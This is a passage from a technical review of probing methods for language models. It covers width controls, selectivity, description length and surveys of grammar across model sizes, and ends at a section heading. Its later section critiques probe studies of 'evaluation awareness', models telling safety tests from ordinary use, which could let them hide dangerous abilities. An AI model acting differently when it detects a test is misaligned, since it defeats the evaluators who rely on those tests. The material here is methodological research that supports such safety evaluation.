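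In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used a dimension-matched control in a different setting. Their "encoding probe" reverses the usual direction and predicts a model's representation from known features of the input. They removed one block of features and measured how much worse the prediction became. The block describing words had 100 dimensions and the block describing sound had 25, so the comparison was unequal. When they reduced the word block to 25 principal components, it kept on average about 57% of its contribution to predicting a speech model's representation, and with 10 components it kept about 29%.

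Shen and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the word block's contribution reflects its dimensionality. But this experiment can't separate dimensionality from content, because the 75 discarded components also described the words. In another control, they shuffled a block across examples instead of removing it, which kept the number of inputs but destroyed their meaning. The results closely matched those from removing the block, so with about 230,000 examples, meaningless inputs neither helped nor hurt. The 75 discarded components therefore probably carried real information.

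To compare models with the same trick, a researcher could pad the narrower model's vectors with shuffled columns until they are as long as the wider model's. This would give both probes the same number of weights without discarding anything. The padding would not cancel the benefit of averaging, because shuffled columns carry no signal.

### Untrained copies of each model

An untrained copy has the same depth, width and connections as the original model, but random weights. The researcher probes both and subtracts the copy's accuracy from the original's. Suppose a small model scores 80% and its untrained copy 55%, while a large model scores 90% and its copy 62%. Training then adds 25 points in the small model and 28 in the large one, so 3 points of the original 10-point gap remain. Unlike a projection, this method also corrects for averaging and useful random features, since an untrained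 network benefits from both. Wieting and Kiela recommended this baseline and insisted that it have the same width as the model. If a 4,096-dimensional encoder is compared with a 300-dimensional average, the encoder gets credit for gains that a random matrix would also have produced.

Researchers have to decide how much of the model to reset. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) compared the trained BERT-base with two copies, one with its layers reset and one with both its layers and its word embeddings reset. They used a small neural network as the probe.

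| Task | Trained | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

For parts of speech, training adds 21 points, but a reset copy of the model recovers 17 of them when it is given the trained embeddings. For grammatical dependencies, the layers account for 23 of the 34 points that training adds. A size comparison can legitimately reset either the whole model or only the layers, but only the first counts a better embedding table as part of the larger model's gain.

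The choice of probe also affects the result. Cao and colleagues tested a probe that adds almost no new weights and instead searches for weights inside BERT to switch off until the remaining ones perform the task. For dependencies, this probe scored 33 points higher on BERT than on a copy with reset layers, compared with a 23-point difference for the ordinary probe.

Subtracting the untrained score assumes that width helps the trained model and its untrained copy equally, which may not be true. If training concentrates a model's vectors in a few directions, width helps the trained model less than the untrained copy, and the subtraction removes more than width added to the trained score. Scores near 100% cause a similar error, because a large model can't show a gain of 28 points if its untrained copy already scores 80%.

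### Control tasks and selectivity

Another way to measure how much a probe can achieve by itself is to train it on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

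Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the switch to transformers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the neural network could have got much of its score by memorising words. When they reduced its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy fell only to 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular method of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

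In a size comparison, selectivity subtracts the part of the wider model's advantage that comes from easier memorisation. But the control score also depends on the representation. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A larger model whose upper layers make word identity harder to read would gain selectivity in the same way, without encoding the property any better.

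In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity and the untrained baseline gave conflicting results. The method feeds a task to the language model as a prompt, and it reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, yet it also extracted the least from random models. The paper suggests that a pretrained representation can itself help with the control task, so the control score does not measure the probe alone. Pimentel and colleagues also object to the task's design. In a control task, a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always a verb, unlike in real language, and the best model for the task is a pure memoriser.

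For a property of whole sentences, giving each sentence its own coin-flip label doesn't correct for width, because the control score is 50% at any width and selectivity is just accuracy minus 50 points. Shuffled labels, which Li and Kim use, are good for testing whether a probe beats chance, but they don't correct for width either. A control that does needs labels that follow a pattern the probe could learn and that carries over to the test set.

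*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning leads a model to the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they use more than position. A comparable control for relative clauses would assign random labels to "who", "which" and "that".

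### Description length

Accuracy measures how well a probe performs after training, but not how many labelled examples it needed to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once by treating probing as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the representations of n sentences, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

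In the "online" version of the method, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any compression. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way until Bob has all the labels. With K possible labels and S cut-off points t₁ to t_S = n, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

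where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples gives to the correct labels. Voita and Titov set the first cut-off at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled it each time.

In a hypothetical comparison, the probes on two models both end up at 90% accuracy on Mosbach and colleagues' 42,720 training sentences. The first model's probe scores 80% up to the 2,670th sentence and 90% from then on, while the second's stays at 80% up to the 10,680th. If the probes' probabilities match their accuracies, encoding a label takes 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.47 bits at 90%. The total description lengths are about 20,700 and 22,700 bits, so this measure distinguishes the two models even though their final accuracy is the same.

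Another version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and adds their length in bits to that of the labels. It prunes the probe along the way, which also shows how large a probe the task required. The two versions gave similar results for parts of speech in ELMo. The table gives code lengths from the online version, in thousands of bits. On the same scale, sending the labels without compression would take about 5,100.

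| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Selectivity | Length, real task | Length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but it needs far fewer bits to encode the real ones because it can learn them from fewer examples. Layer 1 is best by description length and accuracy, while layer 2 is best by selectivity. If the ranking of two layers in one model can depend on the measure, so can the ranking of two models of different sizes.

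Description length makes a size comparison less dependent on the number of labelled sentences. If a wide representation does well with 40,000 examples but badly with 500, its poor early predictions increase its description length. Width still affects the result, because the early blocks contain fewer examples than dimensions and the probe's error peaks at a different block for each width. A single block can add a lot to the total, since a probe that gives the correct label a probability of one in a million adds 20 bits for that label. The probes therefore need sensible regularisation. The benefit of averaging over many dimensions also remains, so description length works better alongside untrained copies than as a replacement for them.

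### Probes that only subtract averages

Li and Kim's grammaticality probe is a mass-mean probe, which avoids most choices about training. Its direction w is the difference between the two class averages, and it assigns a new sentence to the class whose average is nearer along w. Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed the method in *The Geometry of Truth* for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true. They point out that logistic regression can miss the direction that encodes truth if another feature has an overlapping direction, because it tilts away from the overlap to classify better. The difference of averages stays on the truth direction. They found mass-mean probes about as accurate as logistic regression, and changes along the mass-mean directions influenced the models' output more.

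The probe is appealing for size comparisons because it has no penalty to tune and no error peak. (A version that corrects for correlations between dimensions has to estimate them, which brings the difficulty back.) But width still biases the probe's results, and the bias can go in either direction.

In the example where every dimension separates the classes slightly, a mass-mean probe trained on 1,600 sentences would score about 74% at width 768 and 93% at width 4,096, so almost all the benefit of averaging remains. If instead one dimension separates the classes by two standard deviations and the others contain only noise, the probe would score 84% at any width with unlimited labels. With 1,600 labels it would score about 79% at width 768 and 70% at width 4,096, because each useless dimension adds a small error to w. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty has a similar problem, but it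 can learn to give noisy dimensions less weight.

A difference of averages also picks up everything else that differs between the classes. If grammatical sentences contain "who" more often, w will point partly towards "who". Reporting several kinds of probe is therefore useful. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports mass-mean probes, logistic regression, a small neural network and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes. In 2019, Eger and colleagues asked for at least two classifiers, noting that the ranking of encoders might depend on the choice, and the Qwen3 results support this.

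### Choosing the layer

Picking the best layer inflates the scores of shallow models almost as much as those of deep ones. On a test of 400 sentences, a probe with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2 points. If all layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 12 would average 83.3% and the best of 24 would average 83.9%. Selection would therefore inflate both scores by more than 3 points but give the deeper model an advantage of only about 0.6 points.

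Even that figure is an upper bound, because all layers use the same test sentences and neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two layers' errors were 0.75, the advantage would halve to 0.3 points. A study can measure the inflation directly, as one on the letters in words did (described in a later section). Selection can therefore decide a close comparison on a small test, but it can't explain a lead of 10 points.

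The inflation disappears if the researcher chooses the layer on one set of sentences and reports the score on another, as Wang and colleagues do. The deeper model may still have a layer that suits the probe better, but that would be a real property of the model. Averaging over all layers instead penalises a model for having many layers that do something else. For example, averaged over the five probes, the largest Qwen3 model leads the 4-billion model at the best layer (0.712 to 0.705) but trails it over all layers (0.643 to 0.661). Using a fixed relative depth, such as two thirds of the way up, avoids having to choose a layer for each model, but the property may peak at different relative depths in different models.

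### How many test sentences a comparison needs

Small differences between probes also need large test sets. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, use McNemar's test, which considers only the sentences on which two probes disagree. If one probe alone is right on b sentences and the other alone on c, the test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 0.8. Zhu and colleagues estimated it by drawing many random subsets of the test sentences and counting how often the result was significant.

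They compared how well BERT and averaged GloVe word vectors identify whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. BERT was better by about 3 points in most of their samples. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect this difference reliably, but 4,096 were enough. In another experiment, they added noise to the GloVe vectors and measured how many sentences it took to detect the effect. It took 1,024 sentences with a noise variance of 0.1, and up to 16,384 with a variance of 0.03.

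The standard formula for McNemar's test gives a rough calculation for other cases. If two probes disagree on 20% of sentences and one is 2 points more accurate, detecting that difference with a power of 0.8 requires about 3,900 test sentences. With 400 sentences, the difference would have to be about 6 points. Probes that make similar errors need fewer sentences, because the test depends on how the disagreements split between the two probes. If they disagree on 10% of sentences, about 2,000 are enough to detect a 2-point difference.

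Zhu and colleagues also tried to predict the necessary amount of training data from a small pilot study, using a bound from learning theory, but this worked less well. For BERT and GloVe, the recommended number of training sentences ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million, depending on the pilot, although 16,384 had been enough in practice. The recommendation grows with the inverse square of the observed difference, so a pilot that happens to find a difference of 0.9 points instead of 3.2 produces a recommendation 12 times as large.

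McNemar's test treats both trained probes as fixed, so it accounts for random variation in the test sentences but not for variation between training sets or random seeds. Researchers have to measure that variation by repeating the experiment. A significant result also doesn't show why the two models differ. Width could contribute, since BERT's vectors in this comparison had 768 numbers and GloVe's had 300.

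## Surveys of released models on grammar, deception and awareness of being tested

Most evidence that larger models encode a property better comes from surveys, in which researchers run the same probe on each of several released models and plot the scores against parameter count. A survey can cover a thousandfold range of sizes with little compute, because only the probes need training. But the models in a survey usually differ in more than size, and few surveys correct for width.

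Broad surveys are fairly recent. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 274 probing studies published up to August 2023, which covered 289 tasks and 161 models. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, but had tested only three models on more than a fifth of them. The studies included almost no large recent models.

### Grammar in 25 decoders

Li and Kim compared decoders from five families: nine sizes of Pythia, four each of GPT-2 and Qwen3, three Llama 3 models and five OLMo models. In their first experiment, they trained mass-mean probes (which only subtract class averages) on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They then tested whether the probes transferred to BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentences that each cover one grammatical pattern. A probe counted as successful on a set if, averaged over 100 training samples, it beat probes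 trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 percentage points.

The range of success rates, from 13.4% to 94.0%, depends heavily on the smallest model, Pythia-14M, because each of the other 24 models succeeded on at least 27 of the 67 sets, or 40%. Counting successes can also exaggerate small differences. If a probe scored 4 points above the shuffled baseline on every set for one model and 6 points above it for another, their success rates would be 0% and 100%. Even for the five models with the strongest signal, successful probes averaged only 65.0% to 68.8% accuracy on English sentences.

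The second experiment used the 40 BLiMP sets that mark the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim trained a probe on each set and tested it on all 40, which gave 1,600 combinations per model. Parameter count accounted for 51.5% of the variance between models in success rate at the marked word and 59.0% at the closing punctuation. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest success rate at the closing punctuation, 94.38%, although three models in the sample were larger. None of those three (Pythia-12B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-14B) was among the five models with the strongest signal overall.

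Li and Kim always used the final layer, so deeper models did not get more layers from which to pick a best score, but the final layer may suit some models better than others. They did not control for width, which rises from 128 in Pythia-14M to 5,120 in Qwen3-14B, and a mass-mean probe keeps most of the benefit of averaging over more dimensions. They ran a control on the word just before the error, where there is nothing to detect yet, and no model succeeded. This result rules out false alarms in the wider models, but it doesn't correct for averaging. The nine Pythia models would allow a comparison within one family, but the percentages above pool all five families.

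Probability does not explain the probes' success, although grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim trained new probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical. No model lost more than 3.19 points of average accuracy, and the probes that stopped succeeding were mainly on the smallest models. If anything, correcting for probability would widen the gap between small and large models.

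Li and Kim also compared the probes with the models' own probabilities on pairs of sentences that differ only in the error. The probe ranged from 13.4 points worse than the probabilities to 6.89 points better, and it did relatively better in larger models, with a correlation of 0.79 between this difference and the logarithm of parameter count. All 25 models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability more often than chance, even those where the probe found little. The small models could therefore already make the distinction to some extent, so part of the increase with size in this survey is in how well a probe can read the distinction from the final layer.

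### Holmes and the effect of instruction tuning

*Holmes* covers a much wider range of properties. Waldis and colleagues ran linear probes on the last layer of 59 models, using 208 datasets on morphology (the form of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. They repeated each probe with five random seeds. Their main score is a model's mean winning rate, the percentage of head-to-head comparisons it wins against other models.

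Within two model families, the winning rate rose with size, from about 20% to 60% across the Pythia models and from about 40% to 70% across the T5 encoder-decoder models. The rise was steepest above 0.5 billion parameters in Pythia and 1 billion in T5. Scores for morphology and syntax started low, jumped at about those sizes and then grew slowly, while the other three types started higher and improved more steadily. These curves are better evidence about the effect of size than a correlation across models from different developers, because the models within each family share a training recipe.

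They still don't separate size from width. Waldis and colleagues measured selectivity, which averaged 0.31, but to save computation they did so only for models with 10 to 200 million parameters, all below the sizes where the winning rates jump. It is also hard to tell from the winning rate how much better one model is than another. A model that beat every other model by 0.1 points on every dataset would have a winning rate of 100%, and adding weak models to the survey would raise the rate of all the models already in it.

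Instruction tuning trains a finished model further on instructions and good responses. It leaves the parameter count, width and depth the same, so it helps show how much else can change when size doesn't. The table gives the change in winning rate for four tuned versions of Llama-2-13B.

| Tuned version | Morphology | Syntax | Semantics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-2 | +6% | +3% | −13% | −4% |
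| Orca-2 | 0% | −4% | −6% | −3% |
| Llama-2-Chat | +9% | +6% | 0% | +4% |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | +26% | +9% | 0% | +7% |

The effect of tuning also varied with size. Llama-2-Chat scored 2% below its untuned version at 7 billion parameters and 10% above it at 70 billion. A survey of only tuned models could therefore find a steeper size effect than a survey of only untuned models, even with the same probe. The best model overall in *Holmes* was FLAN-UL2, a tuned model with 20 billion parameters, although the survey included models with up to 70 billion.

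### What a decoder's vector for a word leaves out

Encoders did much better than decoders of similar size in *Holmes*. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, the winning rate was 52% for five encoders and 21% for six decoders, with the largest differences in morphology and syntax. In part-of-speech tests on 20 very common words, BERT and RoBERTa had higher and more consistent accuracy than GPT-2. Larger decoders did better than GPT-2, but even Llama-2-70B, which has about 600 times as many parameters as BERT-base, did not match the encoders.

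Waldis and colleagues attribute this to decoders processing text from left to right. Consider "I know that dog" and "I know that dogs bark". The word "that" points to a particular dog in the first sentence and introduces a clause in the second. A decoder computes its vector for "that" only from "I know that", so the vector is the same in both sentences and no probe can use it to distinguish the two uses. An encoder's vector for "that" can also depend on "dog" or "dogs bark".

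The data-processing inequality gives the general limit. If T is the label of the i-th word in a sentence of n words, and Rᵢ is the model's vector for that word, then

decoder: I(T; Rᵢ) ≤ I(T; words 1 to i)

encoder: I(T; Rᵢ) ≤ I(T; words 1 to n)

Adding parameters or layers to a decoder doesn't remove this limit. The theoretical argument that all models hold equal information about a sentence applies to vectors computed from the whole sentence. A decoder produces such vectors only at the end of the sentence.

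Whether the comparison is unfair depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Someone who needs a separate vector for each word to label parts of speech has good reason to prefer the encoder. But the result doesn't show that decoders encode less grammar. A decoder could compute the role of "that" one word later and store it in the vector for "dogs", which the probe for "that" doesn't use.

If missing context is the main cause, the gap should nearly disappear for labels that the word itself reveals. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested one such label, inflection, which includes whether a verb is in the past tense. For English, linear probes scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer of the encoders and decoders. That supports the explanation, although scores so close to the maximum could hide a small difference.

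The choice of layer may also put decoders at a disadvantage. Training pushes the last layer of an encoder to identify the word at its own position, but pushes the last layer of a decoder to predict the next word. A decoder may therefore have discarded some information about the current word by the last layer, the only one that *Holmes* probes. For labels of whole sentences, *Holmes* averages the vectors of all the words, and in a decoder the early ones lack most of the sentence. Li and Kim avoid that problem by reading the vector of the closing punctuation. Another option is to give the decoder the same sentence twice and probe the words in the second copy. (Pairs of encoders and decoders trained on the same data, covered in a later section, allow a cleaner comparison.)

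Small and large decoders can still be compared fairly, because none of them can use later context. But this limit can hide differences near the top of the scale. If 4% of the words in a test can't be labelled without later context, and the best guess is right for half of them, no decoder can score above 98%. *Holmes* found no very large encoders to include, so the encoders, which have an advantage unrelated to size, are all among its smaller models. Pooling them with decoders makes the effect of size look weaker than it is among decoders alone.

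### Mixed results in newer surveys

FlashHolmes, a short version of *Holmes*, uses 1/32 of the training examples and about 3% of the computing. Waldis and colleagues estimate that it shifts a model's rank by about one and a half places at most. But using fewer examples can bring back problems with width. A dataset of 64,000 training examples shrinks to 2,000, which is more than the width of Qwen2.5-1.5B (1,536) but less than that of Qwen2.5-7B (3,584). Without a suitable penalty, a probe trained on those 2,000 examples could behave very differently on the two models.

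Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used FlashHolmes alongside a study of how well models predict brain scans. They report that syntax and semantics scores improve steadily with model size and that discourse scores rise substantially. The 14 representative scores they give for three untuned Qwen2.5 models follow a much less regular pattern. The table gives six of these scores.

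| Task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference (which expressions mean the same thing) | 0.411 | 0.352 | 0.794 |
| Bridging (linking "the door" to a house mentioned earlier) | 0.789 | 0.798 | 0.683 |
| Which words a negation covers | 0.742 | 0.812 | 0.950 |
| Whether the object is animate | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.805 |
| Number agreement of words like "themselves" | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.860 |
| Adjunct islands (a limit on forming questions) | 0.704 | 0.678 | 0.515 |

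Only three of the 14 scores rise with each increase in model size, from 1.5 billion to 3 billion to 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion model scores higher than the 1.5-billion one on seven tasks, lower on six and the same on one. The average over all 14 tasks is 0.705 at 1.5 billion, 0.702 at 3 billion and 0.737 at 7 billion, so the small overall gain comes entirely from the step to 7 billion.

The individual changes look too large and irregular to be an effect of size. They could come from noisy probes or errors in the published table. How a model's weights are stored can matter just as much. When Oota and colleagues compressed the 3-billion-parameter model with a method called GPTQ, its score on the table's bridging task fell from 0.798 to 0.433, but with another method, AWQ, it was 0.794. Both compressed models have the same width and number of weights as the original.

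Li and Subramani probed every layer of 25 models with between 110 million and 8 billion parameters. Their inflection results are weak evidence about the effect of size, because scores of 0.9 to 1.0 leave hardly any room for improvement (a ceiling effect). They also tested whether a linear probe could identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". Accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first layers and fell in later ones, but at very different rates. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, an encoder with 418 million parameters, it fell from 0.9 to 0.3, while Pythia-6.9B kept a relatively strong score. Comparing only final layers would therefore show a large difference between these models that barely exists in their first layers.

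Selectivity was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for dictionary forms, which suggests that the probe was memorising words in that task.

The survey also measured how many principal components cover 90% of the variance in the final layer's vectors. The number was 446 of 768 for BERT-base and 1,119 of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a vector 5.3 times as wide had only 2.5 times as many components by this measure. For GPT-2 Small it was just 3 of 768, compared with 914 of 1,600 for GPT-2 XL. A few dominant directions can hurt a mass-mean probe, because it doesn't rescale the dimensions and any error along a dominant direction can outweigh the signal. If a few directions also dominate the vectors of closing punctuation marks, Li and Kim's probe may give GPT-2 Small too low a score for reasons unrelated to grammar.

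### A survey of behaviour instead of representations

Tests of a model's behavior use no probe, so they avoid the problem of probe width. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) gave standard tests to 23 models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Their score for linguistic competence combines the grammar test BLiMP, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and three tests of how the meanings of two sentences relate. Their score for internal factual knowledge comes from trivia questions and questions that invite common misconceptions, which the models answered without reference text.

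The logarithm of parameter count explained about 50% of the variance in linguistic competence and 81% in factual knowledge. The fitted lines rose by 0.029 and 0.059 per unit of the logarithm. Judging by the published scores, this is the natural logarithm, so for every tenfold increase in parameters, scores rise by about 6.7 points out of 100 for linguistic competence and 13.6 for factual knowledge. Collado-Montañez and colleagues conclude that size matters more for memorising facts than for core language ability. In probing, too, a size effect found for one property may not apply to another.

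The 50% figure is close to the 51.5% and 59.0% that Li and Kim found with probes, which makes it less likely that their whole trend is an artefact of width. But this is weak evidence, because the two surveys measure different things and the share of variance depends on which models a survey includes (the subject of the next section).

Models of the same size can also differ greatly in linguistic competence. Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.1 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 58.0, a difference that corresponds to about a 45-fold increase in parameters on the fitted line. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored higher than Gemma-2-9B (62.1 against 60.6), which is 19 times as large. The effect of size also differs between families. The last column below shows the score difference between the smallest and largest model in each family, converted to a tenfold increase in parameters.

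| Family | Parameters | Linguistic competence | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0.135B to 1.71B | 56.9 to 58.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.61B to 9.24B | 58.9 to 60.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24B to 8.03B | 59.4 to 62.3 | 3.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.48B to 32.2B | 65.1 to 71.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.494B to 32.8B | 62.1 to 76.9 | 8.1 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67B to 10.3B | 63.7 to 71.7 | 10.0 |

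Two end points give only a rough slope, especially for Gemma 2, whose models differ in size by a factor of less than four. Still, every family improves with size, and most improve more slowly than the pooled line. The tests also measure more than knowledge of language, since a model may understand two sentences and still answer wrongly because it handles the question format badly. Larger models may also handle the format better.

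### Awareness of being tested

AI safety researchers use similar surveys to estimate the risk that a model could hide a dangerous ability during a safety test. To do this, the model would have to tell the test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, and argued that this law makes it possible to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. Their probes measure whether a model's representations separate test prompts from ordinary ones. A model would need this separation to deceive in this way, but the separation is not itself deception.

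They built a mass-mean probe for each layer from 203 pairs of prompts, each pairing a prompt that suggests a test with one that suggests ordinary use. They then scored 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each model, they took the layer where the AUROC was furthest from 0.5 and plotted that distance against parameter count.

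The sample is small for a scaling law. Chaudhary and colleagues count 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but outside the Qwen family they name only ten: five Gemma 3, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and they describe its largest model as an outlier. They removed the Qwen models from the main analysis after finding that awareness did not increase with size in that family, and cited reports that Qwen had been trained on benchmark data. Whatever the reason, excluding a family that contradicts the trend makes the remaining models fit it better.

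Using the distance from 0.5 also gives credit to a probe that ranks the prompts backwards. A probe that ranked most ordinary prompts as more test-like than the real tests, with an AUROC of 0.3, would score 0.2. An AUROC of 0.7 gets the same score, even though in the first case the direction learned from the training prompts has failed on the new ones. Any feature that differs between the two halves of the 400 prompts, such as length or vocabulary, can produce a high score in this way. The study does not report a baseline of random directions, which would show how much of the score to expect from such features.

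Choosing the best layer is a smaller concern. With 400 test sentences, as in the earlier example, and no real signal, it would give a model with 80 layers an advantage of only about 0.02 over one with 18, even if the layers' errors were independent. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models encode the letters in words, measured this effect by choosing the layer on separate data. The best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than that of the layer chosen separately, and on most tasks the gap was not larger in deeper models.

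*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied nearly the same procedure to more sizes per family and found no power law. In the table, relative depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end. The last column shows how often the model was right when asked directly whether a text came from a test or from ordinary use.

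| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
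| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

The AUROC falls steadily with model size in Gemma 2, even though the width doubles from 2,304 to 4,608 between the smallest and the largest model, so a wider vector doesn't guarantee a higher score. Qwen2.5 has no consistent trend. An AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024 on this test, so the drop from 3 to 7 billion parameters is probably more than sampling noise, but the difference between the two largest models could easily be noise. A Llama model with only 1 billion parameters has the highest AUROC.

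Manek also checked whether Qwen had memorised the benchmark. Given the first 60% of a question, the Qwen models reproduced the rest no better than the Gemma and Llama models. All 11 models predicted the benchmark's text less well than similar text. These checks can't rule out that Qwen was trained on discussions of AI testing, but they weaken the case for leaving it out.

Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from late in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to early in the largest ones. One interpretation in the paper is that larger models represent a prompt's context more abstractly and can do so sooner. At least for Qwen, the details suggest a simpler explanation, that the probe at this early layer mostly detects which words appear in the prompt. The best layer in Qwen2.5-14B is at a relative depth of 0.021, which is the first of its 48 layers. The probe reads the input to each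 layer, and the first layer's input is the starting vectors from the embedding table, before the model has related any words to each other. Even if the numbering is off by one, only one layer has processed the text. The probe also averages its scores over all tokens.

The shift in the best layer may also be less important than it looks. Suppose the AUROC has two peaks in every model, an early one from vocabulary and a late one from processed context. If the late peak is slightly higher than the early one in some models and slightly lower in others, the best layer will be late in the first group and early in the second, even if the best scores are nearly the same. Comparing the AUROC at every layer would reveal this and show how much the survey's conclusion depends on the choice of layer. At a fixed late layer, the small Qwen models would have an advantage that they might not have at an early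 one.

The two studies cover different models, such as Gemma 3 in Chaudhary and colleagues' survey and Gemma 2 in Manek's, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a power law that holds across families should also hold within them, and it doesn't in the two families for which Manek's survey includes at least three sizes. The method may also favour certain models. Both studies took it from earlier work on a single Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the largest model in the survey that found the power law is a Llama model of that size.

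### Why forecasts depend on the cause

A researcher who extends one of these curves to a larger model assumes that the cause of the trend will still apply. This is reasonable if greater size causes models to encode the property better and the new model is trained the same way. If the larger models in the sample score higher because they had better training data, the curve will overestimate the score of a large model trained on ordinary data and underestimate that of a small model trained on excellent data. If they score higher because their vectors are wider, the curve may correctly predict how well a probe will do on the next model, but not whether that model is better at noticing a test.

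The number of labelled examples can also change the slope. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits a law in which the effect of D labels on a model with N parameters depends only on D × √N. A model with 100 times as many parameters then needs a tenth as many labels for its probe to cover the same share of the distance to its maximum score. By this law, a large model's advantage in a survey with few labels would shrink with more labels. A forecast based on 203 pairs of prompts might therefore not hold for a probe with 20,000 pairs, even on the same models.

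Such forecasts can diverge widely for evaluation awareness. The power law in Chaudhary and colleagues predicts that probes will work better on larger models, although it must eventually break down because an AUROC can't be more than 0.5 away from chance. A straight line fitted to AUROC against the logarithm of model size is almost flat for Manek's six Qwen2.5 models, falling by less than 0.01 per tenfold increase in parameters. A line fitted the same way to the three Gemma 2 models falls by 0.15 per tenfold increase and would reach 0.44, which is below chance, at 270 billion parameters.

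A laboratory that relied on the power law might save its most careful checks for its largest models and skip models like Llama-3.2-1B, which had the highest AUROC in Manek's survey. It is unclear whether that would be a mistake, because the model was right only 50.8% of the time when asked to identify a test, and 40% of its responses contained no usable answer.

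## Why a correlation with model size across released models does not show cause

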